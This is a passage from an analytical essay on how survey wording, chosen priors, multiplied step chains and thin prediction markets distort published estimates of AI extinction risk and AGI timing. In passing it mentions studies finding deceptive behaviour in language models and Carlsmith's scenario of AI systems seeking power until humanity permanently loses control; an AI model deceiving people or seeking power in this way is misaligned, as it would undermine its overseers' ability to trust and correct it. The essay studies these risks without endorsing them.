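|---|---|---|
| US public, 2017 studies | Extinction, any cause | 0.00001% to 1% |
| US public, five-study project | Extinction this century, any cause | 5% |
| College graduates, percentages | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.000003% |
| US public, earlier poll | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About 15% |
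| US public, AI Impacts polls | Extinction or disempowerment, if very advanced AI is developed | 11% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |

A journalist comparing researchers with the public can therefore report that researchers are more worried (5% against 2%) or less worried (5% against 15%). Neither comparison is very informative, because the questions and formats differ.

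The means vary much less than the medians. In the 2017 studies, the medians differed by a factor of 100,000, while the means all fell between 11% and 18%. If nine out of ten people think extinction is very unlikely and the tenth says 100%, the mean is 10% when the nine write one in a million and 10.9% when they write 1%. The median, however, is 10,000 times higher in the second case. The number people write for "very unlikely" therefore greatly affects the median but barely affects the mean, which depends instead on a few very worried respondents.

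The XPT isolated the effect of who answers by asking superforecasters, AI experts and the public the same question about extinction caused by AI. Their medians differed by a factor of eight at most. Changing the format moved the public's median by a factor of 600,000, the largest format effect reported in this field. The gap between the researchers' 17 and 34 years was only twofold, but the survey had assigned them to their questions at random, so differences in who answered are unlikely to explain it.

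In some surveys, who responds matters more than how the question is worded. In a 2026 survey, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 25% for human extinction by 2100. The summit is a meeting for people who work on preventing such disasters. Many of the respondents lead AI safety organisations and are used to stating probabilities, so they are unlikely to have meant one in a million. But people who think extinction is very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing it. Even in this group, the answers differed by a factor of at least 100. The 25% is good evidence of what people in this field believe, but it should not be quoted as the view of AI experts in general.

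The Harvard audience gave even higher figures. In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people at an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. The event included a talk, a conversation between two sides and audience questions. Before it, the audience's median was in the 40–60% bin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 70% afterwards among the 89 people whose answers could be matched.

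The question asked about "unimpeded AI development", so it left out the possibility that governments step in. Someone who answers 70% on that assumption, and thinks there is a 50% chance of effective regulation, could report an overall risk of 35% without contradicting themselves. The audience was also self-selected.

The same people filled in the same questionnaire twice, so neither the wording nor the choice of audience can explain the rise. But if all the bins were 20 points wide, the smallest rise the median could show was from 50% to 70%, the middle of the next bin up. A shift from 58% to 62% would look the same as one from 50% to 70%. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers hoped for, especially as one organiser had co-written the book.

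The polls with the argument about music suggest a way to test whether the case for extinction persuaded the Harvard audience. A second audience, recruited through the same advertisement, could hear an equally lively talk about AI and the music industry and fill in the same two questionnaires. If their median also rose by one bin, the rise at Harvard would be poor evidence of persuasion.

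## How an arbitrary prior can determine the result

A survey respondent who has no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is can still produce a number by treating every possibility as equally likely. Keynes named this rule the principle of indifference. It works for a die because the six faces are physically alike, but it works badly when there is no factual basis for deciding how many possibilities there are.

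Suppose Erin lists two outcomes, "doom" and "no doom". The principle of indifference gives her 50% for doom. If she instead lists four outcomes, say a flourishing society, a mediocre one, a permanent dictatorship and extinction, she gets 25% for extinction. If she then splits extinction into accidents and deliberate attacks, two of her five outcomes are extinctions and the figure rises to 40%, even though she has learned nothing about AI since her first list.

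She can't avoid the problem by assuming ignorance about the probability itself, because there are several reasonable ways to represent that ignorance and they give different averages. If she treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average is 50%. If she treats every order of magnitude from one in a million up to certainty as equally likely, the average is about 7%, and moving the lower limit to one in a billion lowers it to about 5%.

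### Answering "fifty-fifty"

Many people seem to apply something like this principle without being told to. Several surveys in the 1990s asked people to estimate the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and got suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced these answers to questions that left a blank for the number. Some people wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they had no idea. The excess disappeared when the questions offered a scale with explicit options.

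Answers of 50% that mean "no idea" cause problems in calculations. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, looked at how analysts could redistribute the surplus 50s. In Grace's survey of AI researchers, the mean answer for extinction or severe disempowerment was 16.2%. If one respondent in ten had written 50% to mean "no idea", their answers would account for five of those 16.2 percentage points but would have little effect on the median.

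When people assign probabilities to more than two options, they drift towards an equal share for each, or 1/N for N options. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed this in experiments in 2005. They think people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. Participants who knew more about a subject drifted less, but even leading experts in decision analysis drifted somewhat.

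For example, suppose a respondent believes, after careful thought, that catastrophe has a 4% chance, but she starts by giving each listed outcome an equal chance and moves only halfway from there to 4%. She will answer 27% if the questionnaire lists two outcomes and 12% if it lists five. Her answer is only partly a placeholder, because it still depends on her opinion, but the person who wrote the list has influenced it more than she has.

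### How much evidence it takes to overcome a prior

A bad starting point matters less if there is plenty of evidence to correct it. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the correction, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The rule is

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

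Suppose two people agree that the evidence favours catastrophe by 3 to 1. One started at 1%, so her new odds are 3 to 99, or about 3%. The other started at 50%, so his are 3 to 1, or 75%. They have read the same papers and drawn the same lessons from them, and the whole of the remaining disagreement comes from their priors. Stronger evidence would bring them together:

| Evidence favours catastrophe by | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
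|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 3% | 25% | 75% |
| 30 to 1 | 23% | 77% | 97% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The ratios from independent findings multiply, so seven findings that each favour catastrophe by 3 to 1 would together favour it by more than 2,000 to 1, enough to outweigh a ratio of 1,000 to 1. For the same reason, doctors who disagree about a patient usually agree after enough tests. Such agreement requires that the findings are independent, that people roughly agree on how strong each one is, and that nobody started at exactly 0 or 100%.

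Evidence about AI catastrophe is often not independent, and people disagree about how strong it is. Ten papers that find the same deceptive behaviour in similar models amount to little more than one finding. A worried reader may think the behaviour is five times more likely if advanced AI will be dangerous than if it won't be. A sceptic may think it is about equally likely in both cases, because models trained on human writing would imitate human deception either way.

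Safe years also do little to settle which estimate is right. If one person puts the annual risk at 1% and another at 0.01%, the chance of getting through ten years safely is 90.4% on the higher estimate and 99.9% on the lower one. A safe decade therefore favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 300 safe years to favour it by 20 to 1, and years in which nobody had built a dangerous system shouldn't count.

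### Laplace's rule and the date of AGI

Forecasters have put more work into choosing a prior for when someone will build artificial general intelligence than for whether it will end badly. The simplest approach goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far.

Applied to AGI, his method treats each year of research like a toss of the coin of unknown bias, and the same formula holds. After n failed years, the probability that the next year fails too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To get the probability that the next m years all fail, we multiply:

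(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Everything in the middle cancels. The chance of a first success within m more years is therefore

m/(n + m + 1).

AI researchers date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If we count the 70 years from then to 2026 as failures, the chance of AGI in the next decade is 10/81, or about 12%. But someone could reasonably start in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the current wave of research. That leaves 14 failed years and gives 10/25, or 40%, so the choice of start date more than triples the answer.

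*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, identified a worse problem. Someone who applied Laplace's rule in 1956, counting in years, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in two-year periods would have made the ten-year figure 83%, and counting in months would have made it 99%. The result depends on how time is divided, just as Erin's depended on how the outcomes were divided.

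The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended the rule in the comments on Davidson's forum post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*. He pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers were that hopeful, since they expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. He also showed that the choice of unit stops mattering as years pass without AGI. If there is no AGI by 2028, the chance of getting it by 2036 is about 10% whether one counts in years or days. Davidson agreed, but replied that the unit stops mattering only after the rule has given a high probability to an AGI that didn't arrive. Sempere is right about the arithmetic, but a rule that has already failed in this way is a poor guide to the next decade.

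### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept Laplace's framework but replaced the 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower one. If the first-year chance is 1/N, then in the version he preferred, the chance of success within m years after n failures becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1),

which is Laplace's formula when N is 2. For N he looked at history. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the many fields that had failed. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Technologies that transformed the nature of work had been rare enough to suggest a figure below 1 in 130.

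He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. With 64 years of failure so far and 16 years left until the end of 2036, the range gives 1.5% to 8.9%, and his best guess gives 4.2%. He called all the historical arguments fairly weak and thought a reader could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

He then measured effort by growth in researchers' work or in computing power instead of by calendar years. Both were growing fast, so the years ahead counted as more attempts, and his central figure rose from 4% to 8% when he used researchers and to 15% when he used computing power. He averaged all these results, using weights he set by intuition, and got 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

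A prior can even push the result in the opposite direction from the one its user intends. In one of Davidson's examples, someone gives a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. Because the rule gave AGI a high chance of arriving before 2020, its absence raises the probability that it is impossible to more than 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If the person instead starts with a lower first-year chance of 1%, the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

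A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the model, called the framework useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" that could succeed or fail. Davidson had already argued that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of possible dates, and that other models with similar inputs give similar results. That is a fair answer, but it means that the inputs determine the result.

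Davidson also deliberately left out everything known about what AI systems can do. The only new evidence his model uses is whether AGI exists yet, so each year without it lowers the forecast, however much AI improves. When he assumed no AGI by 2025, his 8% estimate fell to 4.6%. He meant the forecast as a starting point, to be combined with evidence about AI itself.

That evidence has since become very strong. AI systems now complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. To move from 4.6% to 50%, someone would have to think the progress of the past few years was about 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. That ratio is large but not outlandish, and many forecasters now expect AGI by around then. The evidence may be close to overwhelming the prior on the date of AGI, unlike on the risk of catastrophe.

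Forecasts that use such evidence behave quite differently from Davidson's prior. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with others, had moved their expected dates later by January 2026. In April they moved them about a year and a half earlier, because the length of the tasks that AI could complete had begun doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and because new coding agents had impressed them. Their dates may still be wrong, but they aren't placeholders, since the two forecasters revise them in response to evidence.

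### Chains of guessed steps

A common way to avoid choosing a single prior for catastrophe is to break the route to it into steps, estimate each one and multiply. The best-known example is Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith first released in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would gain them. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Lifland later reviewed the work and filled in the same six steps himself, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

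| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 75% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% |
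| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **30%** |

The estimates never differ by more than a factor of two on any step, but their results differ by a factor of six. Differences compound when the probabilities in a chain are multiplied. Someone who thinks each of six steps is "fairly likely" could reasonably assign 50% to each and get 1.6%, or assign 80% to each and get 26%.

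Several critics think such chains make the risk look too small. Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains it in a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got 2.6%. Harms says people don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. He says they also forget that a catastrophe can happen by another route, and that they avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra stage pulls the total down.

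Multiplying the chances of several steps can give a badly wrong total if the later chances aren't updated on the earlier steps. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance, and if that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. With all six chances updated this way, the correct total is about 27%.

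*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by Nate Soares, shows how far apart two people's estimates can be even with a short chain. Carlsmith had also written a three-step version, with 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. Soares answered 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%, and he suspected even this was too low. Lifland thinks the framing of the steps leads readers to ask whether some particular AI system will take over, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that could.

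Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He wrote that the chain gives a lower limit, because catastrophe could happen without all six steps, and said he would add a percentage point or two to account for this. But he also noted that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. He replied to Lifland that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in misuse, mediocre futures and other dangers he hadn't set out to study. The close match between his long and short versions is weak support for the 5%, since he deliberately made them consistent.

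Bentham's Bulldog defends his own estimate similarly, saying that people often forget to multiply the probabilities of the steps and so find a detailed story more convincing than they should. Both sides have a point, because the choice of steps can raise the estimated risk as well as lower it. In Harms's own example, someone divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. These seemingly cautious numbers imply a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

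Another criticism is that a chain of probabilities makes guesses look like a calculation. Carlsmith's own footnotes support this. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the steps. He published numbers because he thought "significant risk" would have been even less informative.

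The steps do help explain why people disagree. Lifland and Carlsmith gave the same answer on when the technology will arrive, and most of the gap between their estimates comes from disagreement over how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could contain a failure. The steps also help readers work out how news should change an estimate. If a reader accepts Carlsmith's original figures but has become certain of the first two steps, because companies are building AI agents as fast as they can, the remaining four steps multiply to about 10%, twice his original estimate. That is probably still too low for someone with his views, because AI that arrives early leaves less time to work on safety.

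### Varying the prior

Anyone who publishes a number that rests on a prior can rerun the calculation with other priors that a reasonable person might hold. Doing this for AGI between 2026 and 2036, with the formulas above and calendar years as trials, gives the following:

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
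| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The answers range from 0.9% to 40%, a factor of more than 40, though the evidence is the same throughout. Davidson would drop the top row, since almost nobody should expect a project this ambitious to succeed in its first year. The remaining answers range from 0.9% to 8.1%, and the start date then matters much less than the first-year chance. An analyst with time for only one more piece of research should therefore study how long comparable projects have taken.

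The range widens when one uncertain prior is multiplied by another. If we combine the full range from this table with a 1% to 50% chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe, the risk from AGI built in the next decade is between 0.01% and 20%. Most published estimates for similar periods fall within that range. Anyone who publishes a single figure from such a calculation should also give the range.

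An arbitrary prior does no harm if the decision would be the same across the whole span, as it was for the engineer with the sabotage monitor. Otherwise, the choice of prior determines the decision.

A test of this kind can still fail if the ranges are too narrow. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would have that much. Her median date was in the 2050s. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that she got most of the hard parts right. But she assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, and the true figure was closer to 200%. She had said that she had researched this input least.

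Together with some smaller errors, this meant that the effective computation available for training AI grew about 10.7-fold a year, where Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. A millionfold increase takes almost 11 years at her rate and under six at the actual rate. Davidson's later model, which built on Cotra's work and was separate from his report on priors, gave a median of 2043. When the analyst John Crox put measured values into the model, the date moved to 2030.

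Cotra had discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers try their own values. Even so, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it for using single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress.

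## How a thin market produces a price

Prediction sites show each market as a percentage, often even when almost nobody has traded. In a thin market, where orders are so few that a small trade moves the price a long way, that percentage depends heavily on how the site calculates it. This weakens a market's apparent advantage over a model, which is that its price comes from people who risk money on their beliefs rather than from a prior that a modeller has to choose.

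### Bids, asks and the displayed percentage

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, use order books, which are public lists of offers to buy and sell. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No contract does the reverse. The bid is the highest price anyone is offering for Yes, and the ask is the lowest price anyone is offering to sell it for. The spread is the difference between the two, and the midpoint is their average. An offer to buy No at 30 cents counts as an offer to sell Yes at 70 cents, because a Yes and a No together always pay $1.

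Suppose a new market asks whether an AI system will run a hospital by 2035. One person offers to buy Yes at 30 cents, and another offers to sell it at 70. The midpoint is 50%, although nobody has traded at that price. The buyer may think the chance is 35% and the seller 40%, with each hoping for a good deal, so the midpoint can be higher than both estimates.

A wide spread can also have a considered estimate at its midpoint. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom in which a dealer uses the spread to cover her losses to customers who know more than she does. Suppose she puts the chance of Yes at 50%, and thinks that 40 of every 100 customers already know the outcome while the other 60 buy or sell at random. If the answer will be Yes, 70 customers will buy (the 40 and half of the 60). If it will be No,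 only 30 will. A purchase therefore raises her estimate to 70%, and she would lose money on average by selling for less than 70 cents. By the same reasoning, she bids no more than 30 cents. The midpoint is her real estimate, but an onlooker can't tell her quotes from those of the two bargain hunters.

Polymarket displays the midpoint between the bid and the ask if they are 10 cents or less apart, and the price of the last trade if the gap is wider. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, a visitor sees 37%. If the bid is 30 and the ask is 70, the visitor sees the last trade price, which may be weeks old. Polymarket sets no opening price, so the first one appears when, for example, someone offers to pay 60 cents for Yes and someone else offers to pay 40 for No.

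Other websites and programs can also fetch Polymarket's prices automatically. If they request the last trade price for a contract that has never traded and has no orders, they receive 0.5, which Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books* calls a "placeholder". A program that doesn't check for this will record a 50% chance.

In May 2025, Kalshi displayed the price of the last Yes trade. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a market on whether US inflation in April had been above 0.3%. The bid was 28 cents, the ask was 32 and the last trade was at 28, so the site showed 28%. Anyone could have changed that to 32% by buying one contract for 34 cents, including the fee. In a market with a bid of 30 and an ask of 70, the site would show 70% after a purchase and 30% after a sale.

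Kalshi's help page *How are prices determined?* describes the price as the market's perceived probability but gives no rule for which price the site displays. Kalshi also gives readers inconsistent advice. It tells people who don't trade that they can "just reference the Kalshi prices", but its *Price Graph* warns that the graphs "don't offer absolute probabilities".

### Trading against a program

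In 2003, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to keep prices steady when there are few traders. People trade with a program, called an automated market maker, that always quotes a price. Under his logarithmic market scoring rule, raising the price of Yes from p to q costs

b · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is an amount of money chosen by whoever sponsors the market. The larger b is, the harder it is to move the price.

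With b at $100, raising the price from 50% to 70% costs 100 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about $51. The trader gets about 85 Yes contracts, at an average of 60 cents each. Each purchase raises the price slightly, so someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain by buying until the price reaches 70% and to lose on anything bought after that.

| Raising the price from 50% to | Cost if b is $100 | Cost if b is $1,000 |
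|---|---|---|
| 55% | $11 | $105 |
| 70% | $51 | $511 |
| 90% | $161 | $1,609 |
| 99% | $391 | $3,912 |

The sponsor covers the program's losses. In a market with two outcomes that opens at 50%, these can't exceed b × ln 2, which is about $69 when b is $100.

Such programs stop a single small order from making the price jump, but the protection they give depends on how much money the sponsor puts up. Reddy argues in *How Prediction Markets Handle Liquidity, Noise, and Manipulation* that they have solved the problem of thin order books, and that forcing a price to 99% becomes "prohibitively expensive". But $391 is not prohibitive. Kalshi and Polymarket instead set their prices by matching traders with one another.

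The program also needs an opening price, which traders do not influence. If a sponsor using Hanson's rule starts with no contracts sold, every outcome opens at the same price, which is 50% for two outcomes and 20% for five. This is the principle of indifference again, so the opening price also depends on how someone divided up the outcomes.

On Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency called mana, the person who writes the question chooses the opening probability. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an early version of its documentation, explains that the question writer paid a 100-mana fee, which went into a pool for traders to bet against. The program's formula differed from Hanson's and held constant a weighted geometric mean of the Yes and No contracts in the pool. If the market opened at 50%, a first bet of 50 mana on Yes would have raised the price to about 69%, ignoring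 fees. Manifold now fills trades from other users' standing orders first and uses the program for the rest. Until somebody bets, the displayed percentage is the question writer's choice, which may be a careful forecast of 8% or a 50% entered for lack of a better idea.

### AI markets quoted by bloggers

In March 2026, a LessWrong user examined the trading behind several AI markets that the widely read bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz had quoted. One, a Polymarket market on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion, stood at 90%. Someone could have pushed it down to 75% with $59, or with $370 counting the orders on the Yes side as well. Alexander had also quoted a Manifold market that had almost no activity between 9 and 15 March.

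Alexander also gives the example of a contract meant to track the value of Anthropic's shares, traded on a small platform called Ventuals. Over four days its price fell from $530 to $480 and then recovered, which looked like a reaction to news. About $600,000 changed hands over those days, but judging by the order book at the time of the analysis, a sale of $40,000 was enough to lower the price by about 10%. One person who sold on the news and bought back the next day could have caused the whole movement.

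Mowshowitz quoted markets on whether Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, would ban Anthropic's Claude models by the end of March, and wrote that the Polymarket price had "crashed to 15%". According to the LessWrong user's notes, a $1,000 trade on the day of his newsletter would have moved that price by 20 percentage points. The matching Kalshi market had a spread of about 40 cents, so its displayed odds could change by more than 20 points depending on whether the last trader had bought or sold. Bürgi and colleagues excluded contracts with a final spread above 20 cents from their study of Kalshi's accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about markets like this one.

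Markets on other subjects can be just as thin. *Don't just put the chart on the screen* (whirligigbear, 2026) looked at a Polymarket contract on a US strike on Colombia that the *Wall Street Journal* had shown its readers. People had traded about $136,000 in total in the 12 days since the contract opened, while investors traded about $80,000 of a struggling chocolate retailer's shares every day. A few thousand dollars could have temporarily moved the contract's price.

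### How quickly traders correct a price

A distorted price may not last. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis pointed to a Kalshi market on whether people will colonise Mars by 2050. About $500 would push its price to 85% for a moment, but the commenter guessed that keeping it there for more than a few hours would cost millions, because other traders would rush to bet against it. Those traders don't need to have posted orders beforehand, and whirligigbear notes that much of the money available in a market never appears in the order book. Adding up the posted orders therefore shows how little money it takes to move a price, but not how long the change will last.

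Scott Alexander tested this on Manifold, with permission from its chief executive, Austin Chen. A market on whether Chen would be involved in a scandal stood at 4%. At 4:50 one afternoon, Alexander spent 200 mana (about $2) to push the price up to 95%, and by 5:30 it was back at 4%.

Alexander said this wasn't a great example, because a real manipulator might make several small bets and try to move the price only a few points. The market was also unusually active for Manifold (it later had 78 traders), and a sudden jump to 95% was an obvious mistake. If somebody moved a market on AI catastrophe from 8% to 14%, few traders could be confident that the new price was wrong. Another commenter suggested placing random bets in a few inactive markets and watching what happens, which would test thin markets much better.

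Reddy argues that manipulation attracts the people who correct it, since pushing a price away from the truth gives better-informed traders a chance to profit. Under Hanson's rule with b at $100, suppose the true chance is 50% and a manipulator spends $51 to raise the price from 50% to 70%. A second trader can bring it back to 50% by buying No for about $34. She wins $51, the same amount the manipulator spent, if the event doesn't happen and loses her $34 if it does. Her average profit is about $9.

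In a thin market, a small trade can move the price, so manipulating the price is cheap and correcting it earns little. That profit may be enough for an automated trading program, but it won't pay a person to spend an afternoon studying a difficult question about AI. To find out whether prices are actually less accurate where trading is light, researchers can compare them with outcomes.

### Ten years without interest

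Some distortions would remain even if thousands of people traded. Suppose traders can bet on whether an impossible event will happen within ten years, on a site that pays no interest on their stakes. A trader who buys a No share will receive $1 at the end. If she could instead invest at 4% a year, each dollar would grow to 1.04¹⁰, or about $1.48, so buying No is better only if it costs less than 1/1.48, or about 68 cents. The price of Yes can therefore stay as high as about 32% without giving her a financial reason to correct it.

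The same calculation works for events that might really happen, if traders hold their contracts to the end and care only about average profit:

| Traders' probability | Buying Yes pays if its price is below | Buying No pays if the price of Yes is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 32% |
| 10% | 7% | 39% |
| 50% | 34% | 66% |
| 90% | 61% | 93% |

If all traders agree that the chance is 10% and can earn 4% elsewhere, the price can stay anywhere between 7% and 39% without giving any of them a reason to trade. Adding more traders in the same position wouldn't help. A trader can do better by selling early, but only if someone else moves the price first.

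A contract on an impossible event a year away can trade at up to about 4% before traders have a financial reason to bet against it. In 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year traded at about 3%. Many traders must have thought this too high, but they would have earned more by investing their money elsewhere than by betting against it.

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes a study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 markets on the site Intrade. They found that prices were reasonably accurate shortly before a market closed but biased towards 50% when the event was far off. Contracts on unlikely events were overpriced and those on likely events underpriced, by between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points.

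Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. No market lasting much more than a year has yet run from start to finish under these rules, so Maresca tested the effect in simulated markets where language models traded. The markets lasted either four days or two years, with or without interest, and the models received the same information in each case. Without interest, the longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. It also raised the share of their wealth that the models put into the market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

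These results suggest interest helps a lot, but the small bias is harder to generalise from. Some studies have found that language models trade more rationally than people do, and a market on AI in 2036 will tie up money for five times as long as Maresca's. Interest may also be lower than a trader could earn elsewhere. If she expects 7% a year from shares and the site pays no interest, the price of an impossible ten-year event can reach 49% before betting against it earns her more than shares would. Interest of 4% lowers that to about 29%, assuming the price stays the same until the end and she reinvests the interest in shares. On Manifold, users can also borrow mana against their open positions, so less of it is tied up while they wait.

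### Bets that cannot usefully pay

Suppose traders can bet on whether humanity will be extinct by 2036. No one could collect on a Yes contract, so it is worth nothing to someone who holds it to the end, whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%. People who think extinction is likely have no reason to buy, and anyone who already owns Yes should sell it for whatever they can get, which pushes the price towards zero.

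A trader who buys No can also ignore the risk, because she will be dead if she loses the bet. She only has to decide whether her money would grow faster elsewhere. If the market pays no interest and she can earn 4% elsewhere, she won't buy No until the price of Yes is above 32%. Below that, the market may keep displaying its opening price or the price of an old trade. Frightened and relaxed traders have the same financial reasons to act, so the price fails the placeholder test. A speculator might still buy Yes in the hope of selling it to someone more frightened next month. The price would then respond to news, but it would reflect only a guess about other buyers.

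Markets on AI progress can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose traders put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 40%, and think that in half of those cases money will be useless afterwards, because people are dead or because goods are almost free. Of every 100 possible futures, 60 have no AGI, 20 have AGI and useful money, and 20 have AGI and useless money. Traders care about winning only in the 80 where money is useful, and AGI arrives in 20 of those, so they will pay about 20/80 of a dollar, or 25 cents, for a Yes contract. The site would show 25% even though every trader believed 40%. The size of this effect in real AI markets is unknown.

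### What a price reveals about traders' beliefs

Even in a busy market with none of these distortions, the price may differ from the traders' average belief when they disagree. In 2006, the economist Charles Manski showed that a price of π is compatible with an average belief anywhere from π² to 2π − π². He assumed that traders care only about their average winnings and that each bets their whole budget on whichever side looks better.

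Suppose all traders have the same budget and a Yes contract costs 20 cents. A dollar then buys five Yes contracts or 1.25 No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No, so four people must buy No for each person who buys Yes. So 20% of traders think the chance is above 20%, and 80% think it is lower. If the first group believes barely more than 20% and the second believes zero, the mean is 0.2 × 20%, or 4%. If the first group is certain the event will happen and the second believes just under 20%, the mean is 20% + 0.8 × 20%, or 36%. The same 20% price is therefore compatible with an average belief of 4% or 36%. At a price of 50%, the range is 25% to 75%.

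Steven Gjerstad, and later Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, replied that people rarely bet everything they have. Economists commonly assume that people maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which means they bet more when they disagree more with the price but never risk everything on an uncertain outcome. Each person then buys contracts in proportion to their wealth multiplied by the gap between their belief and the price. For the Yes and No contracts to balance, the price must equal the average belief, weighted by wealth. Xue-Zhong He and Nicolas Treich later showed that, within the standard family of such assumptions, the two are exactly equal only for the logarithm, but they still tend to be close under other plausible attitudes to risk.

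For example, suppose nine traders think a catastrophe has a 5% chance and a tenth thinks it has a 95% chance. Their mean belief is 14%. If they have equal wealth, the price will be 10% under Manski's assumptions and 14% under the logarithmic ones. But if the tenth trader is ten times as rich as each of the others, the logarithmic price rises to 52%. Differences in wealth may largely cancel out among thousands of traders, but with only ten, the price may mostly reflect one rich person's opinion.

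Traders can also be wrong on average. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, so the events happened much less often than those prices implied. The interest traders gave up by tying up their money can't explain much of this, because the study covered only the last ten days before each market closed. They show that modest disagreement among traders, together with a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities, would be enough to produce the pattern. If the same holds for AI markets, a price of 3% on some disaster is probably too high even when plenty of people are trading.

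Manski and his critics also assumed a single price at which supply meets demand. As Bürgi and colleagues point out, a real order book has two prices, one for buying and one for selling. The difference hardly matters if it is only a cent. But if the prices are 30 and 70 cents, traders who think the chance is 35% or 65% have no reason to accept either offer, and their opinions don't affect the price unless they post their own orders.

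## How much trading makes a price informative

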